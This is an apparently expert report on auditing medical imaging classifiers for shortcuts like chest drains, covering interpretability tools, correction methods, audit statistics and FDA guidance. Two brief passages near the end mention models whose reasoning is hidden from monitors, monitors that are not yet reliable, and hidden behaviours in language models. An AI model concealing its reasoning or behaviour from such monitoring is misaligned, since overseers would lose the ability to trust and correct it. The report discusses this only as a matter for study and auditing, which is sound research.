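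The hardest problem arises when a drain feature also carries information about pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Adding the feature then makes the model respond partly to pneumothorax, as it should. To check for this, the auditor can compare the feature's strength in patients with and without pneumothorax, separately for those with and without drains. Within each group, a pure drain feature should be about equally strong whether or not the patient has pneumothorax.

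In the invented example, the drain direction (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the lung-edge direction (1, 0). Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.8). Adding twice this vector to the drain-free radiograph raises the probability of pneumothorax from 12% to 40% instead of 69%. But 40% may not be the better estimate, because a real drain may also change the first neuron. Erasing drains from real radiographs while leaving the lungs unchanged would show how much a drain changes each neuron, and therefore which estimate is closer.

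## A worked audit: finding and correcting the chest-drain shortcut

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that follow a shortcut from an unlabeled feature to a corrected model. The team, from Goodfire, trained a pneumothorax classifier on data that made the chest-drain shortcut almost unavoidable. They then had a language model search for suspicious features and used the ones it found to correct the classifier.

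### A classifier trained to detect drains

The researchers built a training set of 1,152 radiographs from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

The image encoder was RAD-DINO, which the team froze so that its weights stayed the same throughout. For each radiograph, the researchers averaged the encoder's output into a list of 768 numbers, *z*. Only a linear readout learned from the labels:

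*s* = *w*·*z* + *b*.

*w* contains one weight per number, *b* is a constant, and a higher *s* means pneumothorax is more likely. The result is an image classifier, not a full VLM, because it has no text input or language model.

The test set had 100 patients, with 25 in each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain status. The readout's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing in any one group. The same readout reached 56.0% when trained on data balanced across the four groups.

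### Searching 12,288 features

The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output and kept the 120 that best separated the pneumothorax images from the others. These could include features for drains as well as for collapsed lungs, because every pneumothorax image in the training set had a drain.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then scored each of the 120 features from 0 to 10, one at a time. For each feature, its input was the five training radiographs that activated the feature most, with the active areas highlighted. The input did not include drain labels or indicate whether the feature was more common with or without pneumothorax.

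The researchers tried two prompts. In the tube prompt, they explained that every pneumothorax case had a drain and asked how specifically a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the general prompt, they asked whether the feature marked something that might be correlated with pneumothorax but was not evidence of it. They kept features that scored at least 8, which left 24 from the tube prompt and 38 from the general one.

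The general prompt found chest drains, ECG leads, text burned into the image, and image borders. An auditor looking only for drains would have missed the other three.

The general prompt never mentioned drains, but it listed "medical devices or hardware" among the possible cues, along with borders, text and positioning. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recognize a suspicious device when devices are on the list. It is weaker evidence that the method would find an unlisted cue, and highlighted areas on five radiographs would probably not reveal a scanner's noise pattern.

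Of the 24 tube features, 18 appeared under both prompts. The other six scored too low on the general prompt to be kept. The perfect link between drains and pneumothorax made the search easier. In a hospital where the link is weaker, drain features might not rank among the top 120.

### Turning the features into a correction

To correct the readout, the team needed the direction in which a drain moves the activations. They used 600 radiographs, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status, and scored each image by how strongly it activated the selected features. Among the 300 images with pneumothorax, they compared the 120 highest-scoring with the 120 lowest-scoring, and they did the same among the 300 without. Comparing images with the same diagnosis helps keep the effect of the disease out of the drain direction.

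The team took the difference between the average activations of the high-scoring and low-scoring images as one direction. Because drains vary in side, position and angle, the team added the main directions in which individual pairs of images differed. Using eight directions worked better than using one, and their span contained about 98% of the length of the drain direction that the team had computed separately from drain labels.

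The team still used drain labels to balance the 600 images and to choose settings on a validation set of 100 patients. The balance matters because the method compares images with the same diagnosis, and if every pneumothorax image had a drain, that comparison could not isolate the drain. A hospital without drain labels could not use the same procedure.

The team then retrained the readout with a penalty for relying on the drain:

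loss = classification error + *λ* × average of *ν*².

*ν* measures how much the score depends on the drain direction *v*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, *ν* is the rate at which the score changes along *v*, which equals *w*·*v* for a linear readout.

In the earlier two-neuron example, with weights (1, 1) and drain direction (0.6, 0.8), *ν* is 1.4. If training changed the weights to (0.8, −0.6), *ν* would be 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 and the drain would have no effect. The lung-edge feature, with direction (1, 0), would still raise the score by 0.8 per unit.

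When the drain direction was computed from drain labels, every type of correction closed most of the gap between 33.3% and 56.0%, including older methods that only remove that direction from the activations. When the directions came from the language model's features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. Simple corrections worked once the direction was known, so the search for it is the more important part of the experiment for an auditor.

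### What 25 patients per group can show

An accuracy of 56% corresponds to 14 of 25 patients. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25) = 0.19,

so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 37% to 75%. For the uncorrected readout, the range is 15% to 52%. The team averaged three training runs, but this does not remove the uncertainty from testing on so few patients.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low in small samples, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. A model with a true accuracy of 65% in all four groups would average a worst-group accuracy of about 55% on test sets of this size.

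Small differences from the balanced readout therefore mean little. Fel and colleagues suggest that the corrected readouts may have done better because the extra directions covered different drain positions, or other cues such as image borders. The improvement could also be due to chance, especially because the team chose the best number of directions using only 100 patients.

The experiment shows that a correction can reduce a pneumothorax classifier's reliance on a chest drain. But even if the improvement is real, the corrected classifier is right for only 14 of 25 patients in its worst group, which is not good enough for clinical use.

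### Rebalancing the data

After finding a shortcut, developers and hospitals can rebalance the training data, correct the model, restrict its use or reject it. Rebalancing is a sensible first choice when the developer can retrain the model, because it gives the model examples in which the cue and the disease occur separately.

A simple change to the data can work as well as a change inside the model. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias bias in bios* examines a method that removes unwanted features from a text classifier. The classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Deleting gender-related words from the biased training data gave an accuracy of 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. The 92.7% figure comes from a single training run, but an auditor should still compare any internal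 correction with the simplest change to the data.

A developer can crop out a radiograph's borders or cover burned-in text. A drain is harder to remove because it often crosses the lung, so the developer needs patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. The Munich collection has 2,979 images without a bilateral pneumothorax, but only 170 of them show a pneumothorax and no drain. Making the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain equal in size would therefore leave only 680 images. Giving the rarer images more weight during training would keep all 2,979 but add no new examples.

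### Correcting planted shortcuts in four datasets

If rebalancing isn't possible, the developer can correct the model directly. The Reveal2Revise framework does this in four steps: find the shortcut, represent it inside the model, revise the model and evaluate it again. Pahde and colleagues tested it on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest radiographs and electrocardiograms (ECGs). They planted an artifact in some training examples from one class, then tested the models on data with the artifact in every class.

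The table shows results for convolutional networks. Much like the drain penalty, the correction penalizes the model when moving its activations along the artifact's concept activation vector changes its answer.

| Data | Planted artifact | Accuracy without artifact, before → after (%) | Accuracy with artifact, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (ISIC 2019) | Black circle in 20% of melanomas | 87 → 86 | 28 → 76 |
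| Digestive tract (HyperKvasir) | Timestamp in 10% of disease images | 97 → 97 | 62 → 96 |
| Chest (CheXpert) | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts | 81 → 82 | 44 → 79 |
| ECG (PTB-XL) | Noise in 50% of cases of thickened heart muscle | 96 → 96 | 94 → 96 |

The importance of the ECG result is clear only in the affected class. With the noise present, the uncorrected model falsely reported thickened heart muscle in 43% of the recordings without that condition. The correction reduced this to 9%.

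The team also tried subtracting the artifact's direction from the activations without retraining. This lowered the ECG false alarm rate to 2%, but it sometimes damaged the model. In one skin lesion network, accuracy on images without the artifact fell from 85% to 42%, probably because the direction also carried information about the lesions. The paper calls this problem collateral damage. Subtracting the direction only when the artifact seemed to be present kept accuracy at 84%. Subtraction also cannot make a model recognize signs of disease that it never learned.

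These corrections are promising, but the researchers knew which artifacts they had planted, and finding an artifact was sometimes harder than correcting it. Grouping similar model explanations revealed the brighter radiographs, but the brightness was not obvious in the images that activated individual neurons. The ECG noise formed a clear group, but the group did not stand out as unusual because half of the affected class contained the noise. The framework therefore still requires experts to examine what the software finds.

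*LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models* (2026) describes using a general vision-language model to help correct a smaller image model, which reduces that work. It reports that the smaller model depended less on spurious features in synthetic and real data, without detailed human feedback.

### Adjusting the scores

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) corrects the scores after the model has produced them. A classifier normally learns how common the disease is in each group of its training patients. If pneumothorax is common among patients with drains, the classifier gives such patients higher scores. The correction recalculates every score as if pneumothorax were equally common with and without a drain.

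For a common rate of 50%, the formula is

new odds = old odds × (1 − *π*) / *π*,

where *π* is the rate of disease in the patient's group during training, and the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Suppose that 75% of the training patients with drains had a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.5, so the new score is 0.33. A patient without a drain and with a score of 0.40 rises to 0.67. The patient without the drain now ranks higher.

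The researchers fitted a separate adjustment for each group on validation data and tested an image classifier on 100 CheXpert radiographs in two comparisons. The first compared images of pneumothorax without a drain to images of a drain without pneumothorax, so relying on the drain gave the wrong answer. The adjustment raised the AUROC in this comparison from 0.23 to 0.73. The second compared images of pneumothorax with a drain to images with neither. Here the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, as expected, because the drain had made the comparison artificially easy.

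The adjustment preserves the order of patients within each group, so it can't make the model better at recognizing pneumothorax among patients without drains. It changes only how those patients rank against patients with drains. But if the original scores had reflected only the drain, the adjusted AUROC would have been about 0.5. Kina and Petersen conclude that the encoder had retained useful signs of disease and that the final classification step was the main problem.

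The method also worked with frozen encoders. With MedSigLIP, a medical image encoder from Google, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 when relying on the drain would give the wrong answer and fell from 0.89 to 0.76 when it would give the right one. The AUROC was now higher in the first case, which suggests that the adjustment may have gone too far and made drains count against pneumothorax, although each comparison used only 50 images.

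Using the correction also requires knowing whether each patient has a drain. If the software wrongly recorded a drain for the second patient in the example, that patient's score would fall from 0.40 to 0.18 instead of rising to 0.67. The researchers labeled CheXpert with a drain detector and kept only the images it scored highest or lowest. A hospital would have to handle the uncertain cases too.

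### Testing the corrected model again

A probe fitted before the correction may be misleading afterwards. If the encoder was frozen, its activations are unchanged, so the old drain probe will give the same results whether or not the correction worked. If the encoder changed, the old probe may fail even though the model still encodes the drain.

Fel and colleagues showed this with bird pictures whose backgrounds predicted the type of bird. When they penalized reliance on one fixed background direction, the encoder began to represent the background in another direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps tracked this change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

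In another test, they removed the difference between the average activations for land and water backgrounds at one layer. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44, and a new linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again within two layers. An auditor should therefore fit new probes of both types and check later layers:

| Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe | Likely explanation |
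|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The cue is still encoded in much the same way |
| Fails | Works | Works | The cue has moved to another direction |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The cue remains in a nonlinear form |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The cue may be gone from this layer |

These results don't show whether the model still relies on the cue. Pahde and colleagues corrected vision transformers until the measured sensitivity along the artifact's direction was 0.00 in all three image datasets. But accuracy with the artifact present rose only from 27% to 31% on skin images and from 25% to 31% on chest radiographs, and stayed at 42% on images of the digestive tract. An auditor who checked only the sensitivity would have wrongly approved all three models. The artifact was probably still affecting the answers through other directions.

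In the ECG model, by contrast, subtracting the artifact's direction nearly eliminated the false alarms, but a related internal measure of reliance rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. Auditors should therefore judge whether a correction worked by subgroup performance, and use the internal measures to help explain a failure.

The subgroup tests need new patients, because a correction tuned on the original ones may work less well on others. For an accuracy near 56%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 95 patients per group, and a margin of 5 points requires about 379. The auditor should also test the other suspected cues, because a model that can no longer use the drain may rely more on ECG leads or burned-in text if these still predict the diagnosis in its training data.

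A generative VLM also needs tests of its other answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues point out that models that write chest X-ray reports can invent findings, miss important ones or put them in the wrong place. Better pneumothorax detection alone would therefore not justify using a corrected report-writing model.

### Restricting or rejecting the model

A hospital that can't change the model may be able to restrict it to patients without chest drains, so that drains can't help it tell patients apart. The hospital should measure the AUROC and sensitivity in this group and set a new threshold, since a model that relies on drains will tend to give these patients low scores. If the model performs well enough, the hospital could use it only before treatment.

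Restricting the model to patients with drains would make little sense for diagnosing a new pneumothorax, because most of these patients are already being treated. For a scanner shortcut, the hospital could limit the model to one machine and validate it there. This is practical only if the software can identify the machine and block images from others. A restriction that depends on busy staff remembering which patients to exclude is much less reliable.

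A hospital should reject a model that performs poorly on the patients who need it if no available correction fixes the problem. Rejection is also reasonable when there are too few patients to test a correction properly. A hospital should reject the corrected drain classifier from the Goodfire experiment on either ground.

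## How often internal tools miss a shortcut or report a false one

The search for chest-drain features found the shortcut in the only model tested, and the researchers had built that shortcut in themselves. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true detection rate above about 5%. The experiment included no model without a shortcut, so it gives no false-alarm rate. As with a blood test, an auditor needs to know the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of models with a shortcut in which it finds the shortcut, and its specificity, which is the share of models without one in which it reports none.

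### Planted signals and three kinds of explanation

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on image classifiers with known shortcuts. They trained the classifiers on hand radiographs, knee radiographs or photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of the training images. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

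The researchers confirmed that each classifier relied on its signal by adding the signal to images that the classifier had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, the researchers called the classifier spurious. If fewer than 10% switched, whichever signal was added, they called it normal.

They compared heat maps with TCAV, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept activation vector, and with influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on an answer.

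Heat maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to test, but did poorly on the blur. To simulate not knowing the signal, the researchers examined only images without it, and the heat maps gave no clear warning. TCAV ranked ordinary clinical concepts similarly in spurious and normal classifiers, so an auditor who had not listed "tag" as a concept would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

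Heat maps also produced false alarms. The team scored how closely each map resembled the one expected from a classifier that relied only on the tag. Identical maps score 1, and two random images score close to 0. For hand radiographs, the four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on spurious classifiers, but also 0.46 to 0.61 on normal ones. For dogs, the simplest method scored higher on the normal classifier (0.76) than on the spurious one (0.71). TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

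The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. A random half learned in advance that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
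|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. Heat maps and TCAV made unwarned participants more doubtful, but only to a neutral rating of 3, which would not stop anyone from deploying a model.

The results from Adebayo and colleagues still apply to an auditor who uses heat maps or concept directions. They give no error rates for sparse autoencoders, automatic neuron labels or copied activations, because the study did not test those tools or any vision-language model.

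Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the measures behind these results were hard to interpret. In their test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, where a perfect heat map scored 1. They proposed training a classifier to judge, from an explanation alone, whether it came from a model with a shortcut. For each planted cue, they used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing.

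With heat maps, the judging classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99 to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set it succeeded even with pictures from unrelated classes that didn't contain the cue. People could see nothing suspicious in those heat maps, so the maps held more information than a human reader could use. But the judging classifier had learned from models with the same planted cue, and an auditor who receives one finished model has no such training set.

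### Heat maps on chest radiographs

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a similar test on classifiers that detect an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to some of the radiographs showing the disease. They then measured how many of the altered pixels were among the 10% that each explanation highlighted most.

Gradient-based methods did poorly. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the cue. SHAP, which estimates how much each image region contributes, did very well on the tag but poorly on the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations, had the best balance. The paper recommends SHAP for checking ordinary classifiers.

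An auditor will probably get worse results, because the researchers knew where each cue was and scored the maps by computer. Their measure also used only images in which adding the cue had changed the answer. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced a classifier, but not which feature in that area was responsible. If the map highlights the space beside the lung, the classifier may be responding to the air there or to the drain that runs through it. Heat maps also can't pinpoint scanner noise, because it has no specific location in the image.

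### Features that split, stay silent or have substitutes

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of cues, but they can miss a shortcut in other ways.

Internal tools can miss a shortcut when they split a concept across many features. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* measures this with the Concept Fragmentation Score, the effective number of features that each clinical concept uses. On chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, the score was 76.9 for a comparison method and 22.3 for a new method that uses radiology reports to align features with medical terms. If the signal for a chest drain were spread evenly over 77 features, switching off one would remove only 1.3% of it, compared with 4.5% if it were spread over 22. An auditor who tested features one at a time could easily conclude that none mattered.

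The new method may help less with shortcuts than with diseases, because it relies on reports that may not mention the cue.

A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that closely resemble those used to label it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied this in a language model in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected texts that activated it, had another model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with good automatic labels, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on at most a fifth.

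Flaws in the new texts did not cause the failures. Human judges rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. The team had excluded about 79% of the sampled features, including the rare ones, so the problem may be more common than these counts suggest. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, so an auditor can't solve the problem just by training one with more features.

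One known cause of missed shortcuts is absorption, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one. In a text model, a feature for mathematics may not respond to algebra because a separate algebra feature responds instead. A feature for tubes might miss one type of drain in the same way. If it responds to only half of the radiographs with drains, removing it can't affect the answer in the other half, and the model's average reliance on drains may look half as large as it is. An auditor can check for this by adding drains of different types and in different positions to radiographs and counting how often the feature responds.

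Neurons present a different difficulty because many of them carry nearly the same information. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier claim that a few neurons reveal when a language model is making up an answer. The study used the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma and asked only text questions. In each experiment, a sparse probe, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, selected between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons. These predicted wrong answers well on biomedical questions, with AUROCs of 0.974 for Gemma 3 and 0.955 for MedGemma.

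The team then checked, in Gemma 3 only, whether these neurons were special. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe had not selected. Refitting the probe on resampled data often gave a different selection. The overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. Another kind of probe, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons among its top choices.

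Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma 3's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selection. A probe that selects five "drain neurons" may therefore be good evidence that the model encodes drains, but the model may have many substitutes for those five. If an auditor switched them off and saw no change, the model could still be relying on drains. Refitting the probe on resampled patients takes little time and shows how much the selection depends on chance.

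### Autoencoders compared with partly random ones

Some features that an autoencoder finds may not correspond to anything the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. The most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000.

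Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, which uses the top-*k* rule, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. If medical autoencoders behave the same way, they are more likely to have a feature for chest drains than for a marker that only one ward uses.

The team then used real activations from the language model Gemma 2, where nobody knows the true features. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions were partly or entirely random. The table gives the results for one type of autoencoder at one layer.

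| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random ones | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Automatic labels were also almost as accurate for the near-random version (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). So a convincing label, or a feature that tracks a concept, is weaker evidence than it seems. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

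Training still helped in this experiment. Across the layers and models tested, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting a concept and 20 of 30 on editing. The near-random version could also learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with fixed directions is the stricter control, and it was clearly worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

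The team also looked at CLIP's image encoder and found that some trained features were clearer than random ones, but many remained ambiguous. A medical auditor can use the same control by repeating the whole search with a partly random autoencoder. If that search also produces 20 features labeled "tube", the labels alone are not a reason to suspect the model.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated features and features that change between training runs among the failures of autoencoders. It also lists false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of relying on internal evidence.

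Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer treat a full explanation of how models work as their main goal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favors work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, partly because developers already need to investigate misbehavior in their models, and partly because a model's written reasoning may reveal less as more of its thinking happens internally. The team has also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and it doesn't consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A medical auditor should likewise not expect a complete list of the cues a model uses, or take a search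 that finds no shortcuts as proof that there are none.

### What a clean audit is worth

How reassuring such a result is depends on the tool's error rates and on how likely a shortcut was in the first place. Suppose that 30% of the models a hospital considers have a serious shortcut, and that an internal audit has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. These rates are invented. Among 1,000 models, the audit would give these results:

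| | Shortcut | No shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 210 | 70 | 280 |
| Clean result | 90 | 630 | 720 |

Clean results and alarms are both informative, but either can be wrong. Of the 720 models the audit cleared, 90 (12.5%) still have a shortcut. Of the 280 it flagged, 210 (75%) have one, and the other 70 are false alarms.

The general formula uses odds, the chance of a shortcut divided by the chance of none:

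odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity,

odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

In the example, a clean result divides the odds by three and an alarm multiplies them by seven. Keeping the 30% starting chance and the 90% specificity, the results for other sensitivities are:

| Sensitivity | Chance of a shortcut after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
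|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 2% | 80% |

If the tool finds only a fifth of shortcuts, a clean result barely lowers the initial 30% probability of a shortcut. The detection rate could be this low for cues such as scanner noise, which people have trouble recognizing in the images that activate a feature.

The chance of a shortcut before testing matters just as much. In the study by Sourget and colleagues, five of the six contrastive models did better on pneumothorax when a drain was present. If an auditor therefore puts the chance of a drain shortcut at 80%, a clean result from the 70% tool lowers that only to 57%.

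The specificity must apply to the whole audit, not to each check in it. If an auditor checks 20 independent cues and each check has 90% specificity, a model with no shortcut will pass all 20 checks only 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. For the whole audit to have 90% specificity, each check needs about 99.5%.

Adding outside tests should help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same shortcuts as the internal audit. Suppose the outside tests have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If their misses are unrelated to the internal audit's, they will miss 18 of the remaining 90 shortcuts, and a model that passes both will have a 2.9% chance of having a shortcut. If they tend to miss the same difficult cues, they could miss as many as 60 of the 90, which would raise that chance to 9.1%. Some overlap is likely, because the same people usually choose the cues for both.

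### A blind test for auditors

None of the experiments described above measured these rates for current tools on a medical VLM. A suitable study would train many versions of one model, some with a planted shortcut and some without, and give them to auditors who do not know which is which. The shortcuts should include local cues such as drains, diffuse ones such as scanner noise, and clues in the wording of the question. They should also vary in strength, because shortcuts that predict the answer perfectly are easier to find.

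One group of auditors would use only outside tests. A second group would have the same number of hours but could also inspect the model's activations. Without the first group, the study could not show whether internal tools add anything. Each auditor would report whether the model has a shortcut and, if so, name the cue it uses. A correct verdict with the wrong cue should count as a miss, since it would lead the developer to fix the wrong problem.

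The organizers would have to confirm whether each model relies on a shortcut. They could do this as Adebayo and colleagues did, by adding the cue and counting the answers that change. Models without a planted shortcut are harder to verify because they may have picked up a natural one. If several auditors flag the same unplanted cue, the organizers should test it before calling it a false alarm. Planted cues do avoid the unreliable drain labels that Pedersen and colleagues encountered in real data.

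The study would need to be large. Measuring a sensitivity near 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 models with shortcuts, and measuring a specificity near 90% to the same precision takes about 35 models without them. To show that internal access raises sensitivity from 50% to 70%, with the usual 80% power, each group would need about 93 audits of models with shortcuts. Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 models for each cue, but those models only had to recognize simple shapes. For a VLM, the organizers could reduce the training needed by starting from one existing model and training each version briefly on altered data.

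Of the experiments described here, the one with 200 participants is the most similar to auditing a medical model for hidden shortcuts. It hid the flaw from half of the participants and included a group without explanations, but it used dog photographs and asked for a rating instead of a named cue. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons used tools more like those in such an audit, since it helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviors in language models, though not medical ones.

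### Using internal tools to find leads

Defenders of internal inspection can reply that a tool can be useful even if it misses many shortcuts. If it turns up a cue that nobody had listed, an auditor can test that cue from outside the model, and a false lead takes only the time needed to check it.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a text classifier that sorted the notes accompanying chest radiographs into "finding" and "no finding". The paper's internal method flagged the phrase "chest examination" as a possible shortcut for "no finding". The researchers then added the phrase to every note, which should not have changed any label. The classifier recognized 2.1% more of the normal notes and 2.2% fewer of the abnormal ones. It also labeled a sentence "no finding" even though the sentence said the examination had found disease. The shortcut was real, but the outside test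 showed that its average effect was small, which the internal method alone had not established.

*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, a model that explains its diagnoses with synthetic radiographs. A radiologist looked for confounders in these images, such as a catheter appearing along with pneumonia. Three radiologists then examined real radiographs and found the same confounders in a large proportion of them. This confirmed that the confounders were present in the data, but it did not show that a model relies on the catheter.

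The defenders' argument is convincing when a tool reports a shortcut, because an outside test can confirm or reject the report. It does not make a clean result more reassuring, because the auditor then has no report to test. It also holds only if there are few enough false reports to check. If each takes two hours to test, one person can check 20 in a week, but 500 would take about half a working year.

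An auditor who works this way should record how many of the tool's reported shortcuts the outside tests confirm. Over several audits, this record will show how often the tool's reports are right. It can't show how many shortcuts the tool misses, because the auditor learns of those only if another test finds them or the model fails on patients.

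## What regulators ask for and where internal evidence could fit

As of December 2026, medical device regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom ask manufacturers about biased data, performance in subgroups and risks to patients. A shortcut audit could supply evidence on all three, though these regulators do not require anyone to inspect a model's neurons or learned features.

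### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists what a manufacturer should submit for a device that uses AI. The recommendations are not binding. The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalizing it a priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

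The FDA's examples of confounding include a ruler in photographs of melanoma and a single instrument that imaged all the diseased patients. The agency also warns that a shortcut is particularly hard to find when the training and validation data share a confound. Its main remedy is independent test data, generally from hospitals that supplied none of the development data. It suggests three geographically diverse US sites may be enough. This can help detect a model that relies on traces of one hospital's scanner, but not one that relies on chest drains, which all three hospitals would use.

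The FDA also asks manufacturers to plan subgroup analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital, equipment and other relevant confounding factors, which would include drains. It asks for enough patients to give a statistically firm result only in subgroups about which the manufacturer makes a specific claim, and for "reasonable numbers" in the rest. With 20 untreated pneumothoraces and a sensitivity of 70%, the 95% margin of error is 20 percentage points, so a serious gap could easily go unnoticed.

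Poor performance on a subgroup can also go unnoticed if the device rejects images from that subgroup. Suppose the software rejects 20 of 100 pneumothorax images as poor quality and detects pneumothorax in 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95% on the images it accepts, but 76% if the rejected images count as misses. The FDA recommends calculating this worst case, since the rejected images may be the difficult ones.

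The agency wants a description of the model that would let a competent practitioner build an equivalent one. If the manufacturer started from an existing model, it should name that model's training data. This matters for VLMs, which often reuse an image encoder and may inherit its shortcuts.

The draft discusses explanation tools mainly as part of what the user sees. The FDA accepts that they can increase confidence in a model's output but warns that poorly designed ones can seriously mislead users, so it advises manufacturers to test them with the intended users. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator published joint transparency principles that encourage manufacturers to tell users about a device's performance, its limitations and, where possible, the logic behind its output. None of these recommendations includes an internal audit.

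The draft has no heading for such an audit either, but the results would fit under existing ones:

| Part of the submission | What a shortcut audit could add |
|---|---|
| Risk management file | Suspected shortcuts, the harm each could cause and how the manufacturer controls it |
| Software description | The origin of a reused image encoder and the cues found in it |
| Performance testing | Results with and without each cue, including tests on edited images |
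| Labeling and public summary | Patients for whom the device is unreliable |

A manufacturer would need to explain how it made any edited radiographs and why they suit the purpose. The FDA notes that a label disclosing a significant weakness in some group of patients may not be enough to control a serious risk, so the manufacturer could not count on a warning that the device often misses pneumothorax in patients without drains.

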